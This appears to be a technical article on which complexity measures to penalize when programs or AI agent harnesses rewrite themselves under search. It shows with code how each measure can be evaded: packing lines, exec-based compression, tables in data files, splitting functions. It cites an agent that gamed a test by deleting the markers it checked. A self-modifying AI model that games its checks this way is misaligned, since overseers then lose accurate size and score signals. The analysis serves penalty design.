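# Which complexity measure to penalize in self-modified programs, and how each can be evaded

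## Why penalize complexity, and what a measure leaves uncounted

A self-modified program is one that has rewritten its own code, prompts or weights, or had them rewritten by an automated search, and that is kept or discarded based on its score on a test. Such programs tend to grow, and a common remedy is a complexity penalty. Whoever runs the search picks a measure of complexity, then either subtracts points in proportion to it or rejects programs that exceed a limit. Picking the measure is the hard part, because each of the usual candidates can fall without the program getting simpler. These candidates are lines of code, token or parameter counts, description length, cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of branches) and compute used.

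### The selection loop

Genetic programming, which predates language models, searches for better programs by randomly mutating and recombining small ones and breeding from the best. In newer systems, a language model writes the edits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, separates systems that retrain the model's parameters from those that hold the model fixed and rewrite the scaffolding around it. This scaffolding, or harness, is the code, prompts, tools and memory that make a language model into an agent.

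The procedure is much the same in all of them. The current program runs on a fixed set of tasks and gets an average score. A proposer (a mutation rule, or a language model reading logs of the failures) produces several altered versions, and these run on the same tasks. The best scorer, counting the current program among the contestants, becomes the next current program. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, a study of harnesses that evolve this way, write the step as

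H(t+1) = argmax Ŝ(H′), taken over H(t) and the candidates of round t,

where Ŝ is the score from a limited number of noisy runs. Some systems keep an archive of past versions instead of a single current one: Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite its own Python code and choose the next parent by its benchmark score and by how few offspring it has, with no term for size.

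*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no checker can perfectly judge whether edits are real improvements when programs are expressive enough to refer to themselves. A perfect checker would always return a verdict, approve every real improvement, and reject every other edit. The proof uses a candidate program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. It performs no better than the current program if the checker approves it, and better if the checker rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way. The score on a sample of tasks is therefore already a stand-in for what people want, before anyone adds a complexity penalty to it.

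### Why code accumulates

The selection rule does not include program size. An edit that adds 40 lines which never run leaves the score unchanged apart from noise, but if the noise is favourable, the edit wins the round and the lines stay. Deleting them later would also leave the score unchanged, so they go only if a proposer suggests the deletion and noise favours that edit too. Proposers often suggest additions. For example, the agent that Zhang and colleagues built reads its own evaluation logs and names the next feature to implement, which generally means adding code. Genetic programming researchers call the result bloat, meaning growth in program size without a matching gain in score.

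Xia and colleagues evolved a harness for legal work, selecting on score alone. Its score on the tasks used in the search rose from 89.4 to 92.8, while its consumption more than doubled, from 1.56 to 3.80 million model tokens per trial. Its average on three other benchmarks rose only from 39.7 to 40.3. A restrained version of the same search ended at 2.42 million tokens and averaged 43.6 on those other benchmarks. The restraints included a rule against unjustified cost increases, a screen for benchmark-specific edits, and an allowance for noise, so the better transfer can't be attributed to the cost rule alone.

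Programs tend to grow, but fairly unevenly. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs in which language models evolved code. On mathematical problems, the best program ended at a median of 1.33 times the length of the starting program. On programming-contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, length hardly changed. About 30% of the lines that the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so part of the activity was churn. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), the code shrank from 80 lines to 59 and the reward rose from 66.6 to 143.6 when the search for a control program went from 45 to 200 language-model calls.

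### Three forms of penalty

The simplest penalty ranks programs by S − λC, where S is a program's score, C is its complexity, and the penalty weight λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted per unit of complexity. An edit is then accepted only if it adds more to S than λ times what it adds to C. The results depend heavily on λ, and theory offers little help in setting it. *Genetic Programming for Evolving a Front of Interpretable Models for Data Visualisation* (2020) observes that people generally have to find the weight by trial. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) adds that a constant weight controls average program size only partially over a run, whereas recomputing the weight during the run controls it tightly. The mildest version uses size only to break ties between programs of equal score, a rule that *Computational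 Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) calls lexicographic parsimony pressure. (Parsimony pressure is any rule in evolutionary search that favours smaller programs.) When scores are noisy, exact ties are rare, so this rule seldom applies.

With a hard limit, the search discards any program whose complexity C exceeds a budget and ranks the rest by score, so no one has to decide how many points a unit of complexity is worth. A program can grow up to the budget without losing points. After that, it has to remove old code to add new code.

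The third form treats score and complexity as separate objectives. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one, and the search keeps every program that no other dominates. Suppose one program scores 80 with 100 lines, another scores 80 with 140 lines, and a third scores 85 with 140 lines. The search discards the 80-point program with 140 lines because each of the others dominates it. The two remaining programs lie on a trade-off curve, and a person can decide afterwards whether five points are worth 40 more lines. This postpones the choice of λ until the options are visible, but it doesn't correct a bad choice of C, which all three forms use in the same way.

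### The five measures

Lines of code is a count of source lines, usually excluding comments and blank lines. A physical count is based on line breaks, and a logical count is based on statements. In C, a loop that prints a greeting a hundred times can take up one physical line or four, but it has two logical lines either way, one for the loop and one for the print statement.

A token count uses smaller units. In source code, tokens are names, operators, numbers and punctuation marks. For a language model, they are the word fragments that the model reads and writes, so a token count means little unless the reader knows which kind was counted. The counterpart for a trained model is the parameter count, which is the number of adjustable values in the model, regardless of their precision.

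Description length is the number of bits it takes to write an object in a fixed code or language. One way to fix the code is to choose a probability distribution over programs and assign each program a number of bits equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A program with probability 1/1024 gets 10 bits, and a likelier program gets fewer. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) defines simplicity this way, arguing that the shortest program is often neither natural nor easy to extend. Statisticians also count the data, and *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the total as the bits for a theory plus the bits for the data given the theory. The minimum description length principle, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, selects the theory with the smallest total.

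Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a piece of code. If the code is represented as a graph, with statements as nodes and possible transfers of control as edges, its complexity is e − n + 2, where e is the number of edges and n is the number of nodes. In a 1996 guide to software testing, NIST, the US standards agency, uses the example of a function for Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The function's graph has 15 edges and 14 nodes, so its complexity is 3. Adding one to the number of decision points, here one "if" and one "while", gives the same answer. Thomas McCabe, who proposed the measure in 1976, recommended a limit of 10 per function.

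Compute cost is the operations, time, memory, energy or model tokens that a run uses. It is a property of the run rather than the program's text, so it also depends on the tasks. Xia and colleagues, for instance, average the model tokens used over all tasks and repeated trials.

### What the penalty is for

People penalize complexity for different reasons, and a measure that suits one reason can be useless for another.

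One reason to penalize complexity is to help the program generalize to tasks outside the search. The more programs a search could have returned, the more likely one of them fits the test tasks by luck. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a bound for programs that are formulas fitted to data. One term grows with the logarithm of the number of formula structures the size limit allows, and a separate term depends on how sensitive the predictions are to the fitted constants. A larger size limit leaves more room for overfitting but doesn't guarantee it. Description length suits this purpose best of the five measures because it counts constants and structure in the same unit, whereas a line count is the same whether a line contains one constant or fifty.

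Auditors want code they can read, and the standard measures are poor predictors of readability. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) reports only small correlations between code metrics and how well people understand code. It also describes an earlier study in which models built on metrics such as cyclomatic complexity mispredicted people's comprehension time by about 30% on average. *Back to the Future* (2026) finds that cyclomatic complexity tracks lines of code so closely that a plain line count often performs as well or better. NIST seems to disagree, saying that the two have no consistent relationship, and gives the examples of a 282-line function with complexity 1 and a 30-line function with complexity 28. Both can be right, because the measures move together across ordinary code while individual functions can still be far off the trend. A search that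 penalizes either measure may well find those functions.

A penalty may also be meant to limit the resources a program uses when it runs. Compute cost measures those resources directly, but the other four measures hardly reflect them, since a two-line loop can run for a year.

Finally, unchecked growth could leave a program that nobody can oversee after hundreds of edits. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend their own code over many rounds, distinguishes duplicated and unnecessary lines from branching that piles up in functions that were already complex. The branching piles up because agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions. Either problem can occur without much of the other. A total line count would reflect the duplication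 but could miss almost all of the added branching.

### The measured boundary

Every complexity measure leaves something out, and the measured boundary is the line between what it counts and what it omits. A line count might cover the source files in one folder but omit libraries, data files, prompts and outside services. A parameter count omits the precision of the parameters. A limit on cyclomatic complexity per function omits the other functions, and a tally of model tokens omits the processor time of the tools that the model calls. A measure can also be coarse inside the boundary. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, the number of numeric constants grew to 1.70 times its starting value, while length grew to 1.33 times, so a line count would understate the growth in constants.

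A program can exploit what a measure leaves uncounted in three ways. Packing writes the same logic more densely, for example by putting five statements on one line. Relocation moves logic out of the measured code and into data, libraries, other functions or outside calls. Resource shifting reduces use of the measured resource by using more of an unmeasured one. For example, a program that recomputes a table each time it needs it is shorter but slower than one that stores the table.

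Moving lines to a file that the measure omits can raise an edit's net value by more than the edit raises the score. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.05 points per line, and an edit adds 2 points and 60 lines. Its net value is 2 − 0.05 × 60 = −1, so the search rejects it. If 45 of those lines are a table of special cases, moving the table to an uncounted data file raises the net value by 2.25 points, to 2 − 0.05 × 15 = 1.25. The search then accepts the edit, although the program behaves the same in both versions.

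### Evasion without intent

Nobody has to plan this. Suppose that, out of habit, the proposer writes such tables into the source nine times out of ten and into a data file once. Selection keeps only the version that uses the data file. In the next round, the proposer reads a program that stores its tables in data files, so it is more likely to do the same.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all relevant to complexity penalties. The regressional variant requires only an imperfect measure. If a low count reflects real simplicity plus some error, selecting the lowest counts also selects errors that make programs look simpler than they are. When simplicity and error both follow normal distributions with equal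 spread, half of a program's apparent advantage is error on average. The extremal variant concerns unusual cases. Shorter code may well be simpler among programs that people wrote for other people, but that pattern need not hold among the shortest programs a search can reach. Selection pressure alone is enough to produce both variants, and the paper mentions evolutionary selection as one form of it.

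The causal variant involves an intervention. Its bluntest form is metric manipulation, which changes the measure directly without affecting the goal. NIST describes a developer who began to report a "modified" cyclomatic complexity, dividing the usual figure by the number of branches in multiway decisions. Under that formula, adding a ten-branch decision that did nothing could cut a function's complexity from 90 to 10. The adversarial variant adds an agent with its own goals, which responds to the measure because the measure affects what it gets. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* documents an agent that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. If a language model moves code out of a counted file, the count falls by the same amount whatever the model was aiming at, but its aim determines whether this is selection or adversarial behaviour.

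The damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If it has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values, so optimizing the measure harder makes the result worse. Size measures plausibly fall into the second case, since one import statement can replace ten lines or ten thousand.

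### Telling evasion from simplification

A falling count is therefore ambiguous, and resolving it requires testing whether the property the penalty was meant to protect also improved. For generalization, that means running the program on tasks the search never used. For readability, it means timing how long people take to predict what each version of the code does. For resource use, it means measuring everything the program uses, including tools and storage, and for unchecked growth, it means recounting with a wider boundary. These checks have to stay out of the selection rule, or they become targets too. The shrinking control programs in *Code Evolution for Control* would be good candidates for such a check, because a drop from 80 lines to 59 with a rising reward would be consistent with real simplification, but packing could produce the same drop.

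Whether an edit makes a program simpler can depend on why complexity is being penalized. In the data file example, counting the file brings the edit back to 60 lines and a net value of −1, so the program has still grown. Moving the table doesn't help with new tasks either, because the special cases fit the old tasks just as closely in a data file as in the source. But the move may make the program simpler for an auditor, since 45 rows of plain data can be easier to check than 45 lines in the middle of a function.

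## Rewriting one program to lower its line, token and branch counts

A function that looks up delivery fees can be written in at least five ordinary ways in Python. It takes a two-letter country code and returns one of 12 fees, or 30 if the code isn't listed. All five versions give the same answer for every code, but their line counts range from 1 to 32, and the cyclomatic complexity of the most complex function in each ranges from 1 to 13.

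### The counting rules

Small differences in the counting rules change the results. The table follows Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015), who in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* count every line that isn't blank or a comment as one physical line, however many statements are on it. Tapader, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Code Refactoring with LLM*, also leave out structural braces, which would take one line off the dictionary version below. Logical lines are counted by statement, so a function header, an assignment, an "if", a "for" and a "return" are one each.

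Character counts include spaces and line breaks, with four spaces per level of indentation. Lexical tokens are those Python's tokenizer produces, excluding its markers for line breaks and indentation. A string of any length is one token. Tree nodes come from the syntax tree Python builds when it parses a program. Each comparison, name, constant or "return" is a node. The node count excludes the labels that record whether the program reads or writes a name.

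The table has no column for model tokens, because their number depends on the language model's vocabulary. A long string is one lexical token but many model tokens. A common word may be a single model token, while a random sequence of characters of the same length breaks into several.

For a program with several functions, McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, gives cyclomatic complexity as e − n + 2p, where e and n count edges and nodes as before and p is the number of separate graphs, one per function. Written as a chain of "if" statements, the fee function has 12 tests, 13 returns and one exit point, which makes 26 nodes. Each test has two outgoing edges and each return has one, which makes 37 edges. The complexity is therefore 37 − 26 + 2 = 13, or 12 decision points plus one. The table gives the highest complexity of any one function and the total over all functions.

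### Five versions of the fee function

The if-chain takes two lines per country:

```python
def fee(c):
    if c == "AT":
        return 14
    if c == "BE":
        return 12
    # ten more countries in the same form
    return 30
```

The nested conditional puts the same tests into one expression on one line:

```python
def fee(c): return 14 if c == "AT" else 12 if c == "BE" else ... else 30
```

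In the version with helper functions, each of four functions handles three countries and passes any other country code to the next function. The last one returns 30 instead.

```python
def fee(c):
    if c == "AT":
        return 14
    # two more countries
    return fee2(c)
# fee2, fee3 and fee4 follow
```

The dictionary version lists the pairs in the code:

```python
FEES = {
    "AT": 14,
    "BE": 12,
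    "CZ": 17,
    "DE": 11,
    "DK": 19,
    "ES": 16,
    "FI": 21,
    "FR": 13,
    "IT": 15,
    "NL": 10,
    "PL": 18,
    "SE": 20,
}
def fee(c):
    return FEES.get(c, 30)
```

The data file version keeps the pairs in a text file, one per row ("AT 14"), and reads them with a short loop:

```python
def fee(c):
    for line in open("fees.txt"):
        code, amount = line.split()
        if code == c:
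            return int(amount)
    return 30
```

These are the counts for the full programs, without the explanatory comments:

| Version | Lines | Statements | Characters | Lexical tokens | Tree nodes | Cyclomatic, highest | Cyclomatic, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-chain | 26 | 26 | 458 | 92 | 90 | 13 | 13 |
| Nested conditional | 1 | 2 | 274 | 80 | 78 | 13 | 13 |
| Helper functions | 32 | 32 | 554 | 125 | 111 | 4 | 16 |
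| Dictionary | 16 | 3 | 218 | 67 | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Data file, reader only | 6 | 6 | 149 | 35 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Data file, reader and data | 18 | 6 | 221 | 59 | 51 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, each code and each fee in the data file counts as one token and one tree node.

A line penalty favours the nested conditional, which is probably the version people would least like to maintain. A limit on the highest cyclomatic complexity favours the dictionary. It also ranks the helper functions above the if-chain, although they are larger by every size measure. Token and character penalties favour the data file, as long as the count excludes the data.

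### One line, the same twelve tests

The nested conditional fits on one line because Python allows a function's body on the same line as its header and has a form of "if" that works inside an expression. The line is 273 characters long and still contains all 12 tests. At the earlier example's penalty of 0.05 points per line, rewriting the if-chain this way gains 1.25 points.

The usual fix is to run an automatic formatter before counting lines. A formatter with a line-length limit would break the long line at its "ifs" and "elses", bringing the count back to roughly that of the if-chain. Counting statements instead of lines works less well, because the nested conditional has only two statements. The number of tree nodes changes less, falling from 90 to 78. The 12 missing nodes are the "return" statements that the expression no longer needs, so the small drop fairly reflects the change. Neither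 the formatter nor the node count accounts for logic that is moved out of the file.

Cyclomatic complexity stays at 13 only if the tool counts conditional expressions. Landman and colleagues do, and they also count the operators for "and" and "or", because a program may skip the right-hand side depending on the left. Tools differ on this, and the difference can be large. Since no fee is zero, the function's body could also be written as

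```python
return c == "AT" and 14 or c == "BE" and 12 or ... or 30
```

This line contains 12 "ands" and 12 "ors", so it has a complexity of 25 under Landman and colleagues' rule and 1 under a rule that counts only "if" statements and loops. Landman and colleagues found real functions with dozens of Boolean operators on a single line. Leaving Boolean operators out of the count changed the complexity of 1.3 million of their 17.6 million Java methods, and by more than half for about 74,000 of them. A penalty needs a tool that counts every construct that can choose between two outcomes, and whoever sets the penalty has to check that it does so for each programming language.

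### Splitting a function

The helper functions spread 12 tests over four functions, which lowers the highest complexity from 13 to 4. With 12 helpers of one test each, it would be 2. A per-function limit therefore barely restricts how long a chain of tests can be. McCabe wanted programmers to split functions that went over 10 so that each part would be small enough to test, and in that sense the limit works as designed.

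The Shape of Code's blog post *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (2018) gives the example of a function with four "if-else" choices in a row, which has a complexity of 5. Moving each choice into its own function leaves a main function of complexity 1 and four helpers of complexity 2, but the program still has 16 possible routes. The post argues that the missing complexity is now in the relationship between the functions, which the measure leaves out. Qt's *What is cyclomatic complexity* likewise explains that a tool computes the figure for each function separately and that a function call isn't a branch in the graph.

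Adding up the functions exposes the split. The blog's example goes from 5 to 9, and the fee function goes from 13 to 16, one more for each of the three added functions. Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, a 1988 paper, gives the general rule. If a rewrite moves code into i new functions, where function j has complexity v(j) and the program calls it from u(j) places, then

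new total = old total + i − Σ (v(j) − 1)(u(j) − 1).

The last term is the reduction from removing duplicates. Suppose a program consists only of five copies of a block with three decisions. Its total is 16. Moving the block into one function adds 1 and removes (4 − 1)(5 − 1) = 12, so the new total is 5. A penalty on the total therefore rewards merging copies, which is often a real simplification, but any other split raises the total by 1.

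Shepperd thought this increase was absurd, because it makes a program look more complex when someone divides it into simpler parts. Michael Tempest, commenting on the blog post, said that the split adds to the work of testing but may make each function easier to understand. So a penalty on the total alone could push a search towards a few enormous functions, and a limit on the maximum alone could push it towards many tiny ones. The obvious fix is to use both. SciTools, which makes code-analysis software, offers averages as well as sums and maximums. An average is worse than either, because a search can lower it by adding functions that do nothing. Adding nine of these to the four fee helpers would lower the average from 4 to about 1.9.

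Even with both in place, tables remain an open route, because they remove the branches from every function at once.

### Moving the cases into a table

Programmers call the dictionary version table-driven code. Its cyclomatic complexity is 1, and would still be 1 with 1,200 countries. The program still searches for the matching country code, but the search happens in Python's dictionary routines, which none of the counts include. This is relocation, as defined in the previous section. Most programmers would also call it an improvement, because the fees are easier to read and change.

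Shepperd reports an argument by R. A. Humphreys that replacing a series of "ifs" with a decision table lowers the count but not the testing effort, because the same boundary cases remain. A careful tester still has to check 12 codes and one unknown code in either version of the fee function. The original count of 13 also exaggerated how hard the function is to read. Vinju and Godfrey (2012), in *What Does Control Flow Really Look Like?*, note that code which seems trivial to understand can have a high cyclomatic complexity, while code with tangled jumps can score the same as a well-structured alternative. McCabe seems to have accepted part of this in 1976, as he waived his limit of 10 for functions that choose among many independent cases.

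The same change lowers one of Halstead's measures, an older family based on tokens, and raises another. These measures sort tokens into operands (here names and constants) and operators (everything else). Volume is N log₂ η, where N is the total number of tokens and η is the number of distinct ones. Difficulty is half the number of distinct operators, multiplied by the average number of times each distinct operand appears. Effort is volume times difficulty. Replacing the if-chain with the dictionary lowers the volume from 468 to 354, because the comparisons and "return" statements disappear. The difficulty rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.3, because the dictionary needs more kinds of punctuation. A search with a difficulty penalty would favor the if-chain because of that 0.2, although the difference is too small to matter to a person choosing between the two programs.

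Moving the data into a file lowers the program's token count further, from the dictionary version's 67 to 35, and adding a country no longer changes the program's text. Counting the file removes most of this advantage. The program and its data together take 18 lines and 221 characters, compared with 16 lines and 218 characters for the dictionary version. They still have fewer tokens, 59 to 67, because the rows in the file need no quotation marks, colons or commas.

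Counting data files requires deciding which ones belong to the program. A file of customer orders presumably doesn't, and a file of fees does, but both are text that the program opens while it runs. One workable rule is to count every file that the search can edit. This still leaves out databases, environment variables and outside services, including language models.

In programs built around language models, prompts should be checked separately. An instruction such as "if the parcel is going to Austria, charge 14" acts as a branch, but a tool that reads only Python will treat it as part of a string. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that measures prompts as well as code. In one component of the agent framework MetaGPT, the tool found 57 branches in the code and 26 instructions in the prompts, 7 of them conditional.

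One measure is the share of prompt instructions that contain a word such as "if", "when" or "unless", here 7 out of 26, or 27%. It works reasonably well for describing prompts that people have written, but it would make a poor penalty. Adding 26 unconditional instructions would halve the share, and rewording a condition as "Austrian parcels cost 14" would avoid the "if". Counting the prompt's words would catch the padding but miss most of the rewording, which is shorter than the original.

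### Packing names, spaces and strings

Unlike the changes so far, packing in the narrow sense does not rearrange the logic. Minifiers, which shrink code for web pages, pack programs automatically by removing spaces and shortening names.

Putting each test and its return on one line and indenting by a single space reduces the if-chain from 26 lines to 14 and from 458 characters to 287. The program still has 92 tokens, 90 tree nodes and a cyclomatic complexity of 13. Renaming the parameter from "c" to "country_code" would add 143 characters to the original if-chain but no tokens. A character penalty therefore rewards replacing descriptive names with short ones. Penalizing tokens or tree nodes instead removes that incentive, but doesn't reward descriptive names either.

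Strings are the weak point of both counts. The whole fee table fits in one:

```python
def fee(c):
    return int(dict(p.split("=") for p in "AT=14 BE=12 ... SE=20".split()).get(c, 30))
```

This version has 2 lines, 23 tree nodes and 34 tokens, about half as many tokens as the dictionary version. These counts would stay the same with 1,200 countries, because the string would still be one token and one node. A formatter can break the line at its brackets but will generally leave the string whole.

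Tapader and colleagues empty every string before counting characters, so that two programs don't differ merely because one prints a longer message. That makes sense for comparing programs that nobody wrote with the count in mind, but under a penalty it would leave the entire fee table out of the count. Counting strings by length, for instance as one token for every few characters, would fix this. However, it would also penalize long error messages, which are often useful, and a search might delete them.

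A search can also compress a program and unpack it at run time:

```python
import zlib,base64
exec(zlib.decompress(base64.b85decode("...")))
```

Here the string holds the compressed program, and "exec" runs whatever text comes out. The unpacker costs 63 characters before the string has anything in it. The encoding then uses five printable characters for every four compressed bytes. If a program has n characters and compresses to a fraction r of its size, the packed version has 63 + 1.25rn characters. This is shorter than the original only if 1.25r is below 1 and

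n > 63 / (1 − 1.25r).

Packing shortens a program that compresses to half its size only if the program is longer than 168 characters. A program that compresses to 70% has to be longer than 504, and at 80% or more, packing never shortens it. The 458-character if-chain would have to compress to below 69%, which is easy for 12 nearly identical pairs of lines. A dense program of the same length might not compress that far. Packing therefore tends to shorten long, repetitive programs, which are also the ones a size penalty is supposed to discourage.

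Packing lowers the token count of all but very small programs, because the two-line unpacker has 18 tokens and 14 tree nodes and can hold almost any Python program. It contains no function definitions, so there is nothing for a per-function branch count to measure. The packed program takes a little longer to start each time, and nobody can read it without unpacking it first.

Banning "exec" and similar functions stops this trick, as does running the counter on the unpacked text. Measuring every program's compressed size removes most of the gain, because the packed version has little repetition left to compress, but compressed size is a different measure with its own problems. None of these fixes works against a program that reads its instructions as ordinary data and carries them out itself.

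### When the data is the program

The loop that reads the fee file is already a very small interpreter. Each row is an instruction to return a certain amount if the code matches. With two more columns, one for a value to store and one for the row to read next, the file could express loops and decisions. The loop would need a few more lines to handle these columns, but after that every change to the program's behaviour could go into the file without adding to the measured code.

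Companies often keep business rules in tables that a general-purpose engine reads, and a language model that has seen such designs could easily propose one. If the candidates then share an engine and differ only in their tables, a penalty that covers only the code is the same for all of them, and the search is back to selecting on score alone.

Branch counts can be lowered to an even more extreme degree. *mov is Turing-complete* (Dolan, 2013) proved that one type of processor instruction, "mov", is enough for any computation. It copies a value between memory and a register (a small storage slot in the processor) or loads a constant. It can't compare two values or choose what to do next, so Dolan's construction uses memory addresses to do both.

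To test whether two addresses are equal, the program writes 0 at the first and 1 at the second, then reads the first again. It gets 1 if the addresses are the same and 0 if they are different. To choose between two values, it stores them side by side and uses that 0 or 1 as an offset to read one of them. Both steps run the same instructions whatever the outcome.

With these two operations, Dolan simulates an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a table of rules specifying what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The simulator stores the rules in memory as linked lists. On each pass, it checks one rule against the current symbol, applies it if it matches, and jumps back to the start. The same instructions run either way, but they have no effect if the rule doesn't match. To halt, the program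 selects an invalid address and reads from it, which makes it crash. Dolan's listing of the main loop has 62 "mov" instructions and one unconditional jump.

That jump always goes to the same place, so it isn't a decision. With no decision points, the simulator has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, whichever machine it is running. Programs differ only in their stored rules. A blog post that shares Dolan's title, *mov Is Turing-complete* (2016), describes a working compiler based on this idea, the M/o/Vfuscator, which turns programs into "mov" instructions only.

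A low branch count therefore doesn't limit what a program can do. Random edits are unlikely to produce a program like Dolan's, and a person reviewing the code would notice it immediately. The more ordinary way to remove branches, replacing a chain of tests with a dictionary, is much harder to object to. Counting the stored rules along with the code catches both. For a table of rules, that means counting its entries, because a cyclomatic tool finds no branches in it.

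### Does cyclomatic complexity add anything to a line count?

McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity because he thought limits on length were inadequate. His example was a 50-line program of 25 consecutive "if-then" statements, which can have as many as 33.5 million distinct paths. It would pass a 50-line limit, but its complexity of 26 is well over his limit of 10. He also ranked 24 Fortran subroutines from a graphics system, chosen because they were troublesome, by complexity, and the order closely matched the project members' ranking by reliability.

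Shepperd argued that for a large class of software, cyclomatic complexity is no more than a proxy for lines of code. In the published tests, he found erratic results for predicting errors, development time and how well programmers recall code. Line counts did better in over a third of the studies. He was also sceptical of the studies themselves, because many used programs of fewer than 300 lines and correlations on such skewed data can be artificially high. This possible inflation also weakens the evidence that complexity and length are correlated, the result he relied on most.

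Landman and colleagues tested the claim on a much larger scale, with 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions from open-source projects. They calculated R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. It was 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C, lower than in earlier studies of individual functions. A 100-line Java method could have a complexity anywhere from 1 to about 40, with rare exceptions above that. Among the longest 1% of Java methods, R² was only 0.21.

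They also offered an explanation for the higher figures in earlier work. When they summed both measures over all the functions in each file, R² rose to 0.73 for Java and 0.70 for C. A file with more functions has more lines and more branches, so both totals partly reflect the number of functions. A 1984 paper in their review found no correlation across individual modules, but reported an R² of 0.94 after averaging the modules in five size groups.

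*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019), however, finds about one decision for every four executable lines in a long-established software library, with an adjusted R² of 0.925, and calls the two measures "almost interchangeable". But that figure comes from a regression line forced through zero. Statistical software usually computes R² for such a line relative to zero instead of the average, which tends to make it higher, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.40. One library may also have a more uniform style than thousands of unrelated projects. The opposing examples in the NIST guide, a long function without branches and a short one full of them, come from *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996), so the measure's inventor helped choose them. They show that a program can score high on one measure and low on the other, but not how often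 this happens.

For a penalty, whether complexity is totaled across the program or limited in each function probably matters more than who is right overall. If Landman and colleagues are correct, adding a penalty on total cyclomatic complexity to one on total lines mostly penalizes size twice, at least until the search starts exploiting the difference between the two measures. A limit on the most complex function captures something a line count misses, but splitting that function evades the limit more easily than it evades a penalty on the total.

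A measure can also differ from a line count without being useful. Xu and colleagues studied 118 components from 18 projects built around language models. They compared each measure with three signs of maintenance trouble in the project history: repeated bug fixes, the number of months in which the component changed, and the number of people who changed it. Cyclomatic complexity had an average correlation of 0.39 with these signs, which fell to 0.06 after they controlled for lines of code. The correlation for Halstead's token count fell from 0.47 to 0.25. The components had a median of 200 lines, and the study counted branches across whole components, so the result applies more to totals than to a limit on individual functions.

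The best predictor in that study was the number of distinct attributes whose names contain a word such as "memory", "state" or "history". Its correlation was 0.40 after the same control. It predicts well on code whose authors had no reason to avoid those words. If the count were penalized, renaming "self.memory" to "self.m" would lower it, and renaming the other matching attributes in the same way would bring it to zero.

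## What can be proved about description length and parameter counts

Rewriting the same fees in another notation could lower every count in the fee-function table. Kolmogorov complexity largely avoids this problem because it is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, however long the object is. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. It cannot be computed, so every usable measure of description length is a substitute for it, and these substitutes have some of the same loopholes as the counts in the table.

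### The shortest program

In Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, a programming language is any computable procedure A that turns some binary strings, the programs, into outputs. The complexity of an object x in that language is

K_A(x) = min { |p| : A(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no short description at all. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, and there are 2^n strings of n bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

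For software, complexity can be measured for either the source text or the behaviour. The complexity of the text is the length of the shortest program that prints the source file. The complexity of the behaviour is the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers, which is the same for all five versions of the fee function. A penalty on how a program is written therefore has to use the complexity of the text.

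Packing barely changes this quantity. One short, fixed routine packs the program and another unpacks it, so the complexities of the packed and original programs differ by at most the length of those routines.

### Choosing the language

The definition depends on the language A. The invariance theorem limits how much. If U is a universal language, meaning one that can run an interpreter for any other, then

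K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c_A for every x,

where c_A is roughly the length of an interpreter for A written in U. To prove it, take the shortest program for x in A and put the interpreter in front. It follows that two universal languages never disagree by more than a constant, whatever the object.

The constant becomes negligible for very long objects, but a search compares programs that differ by a few lines. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's guess from 1965 that reasonable languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which is good enough for a text like *War and Peace*. The dictionary version of the fee function has 218 characters, or 1,744 bits at eight bits each, so a few hundred bits would be a large share of it. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that, for any given string, some machine gives it the minimum complexity.

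Such a machine is easy to build for the fee function. It uses a language in which the program "0" runs the fee function, and every other program is a Python program with a "1" in front. This language is universal. The shortest program for the fee function is now one bit long, and the shortest program for anything else is one bit longer than in Python. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of a little over 1,744 bits, because the definition of the language now includes the fee function.

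Nobody would accept that language, but people do accept standard libraries, which have the same effect. Whoever chooses the Python version and the permitted packages decides which logic a program can use without adding to its length. One possible safeguard is to accept only languages that have a short interpreter on some reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers this and objects that it only moves the choice to the reference machine. Kolmogorov also doubted that anyone could remove the constants "without explicit arbitrariness".

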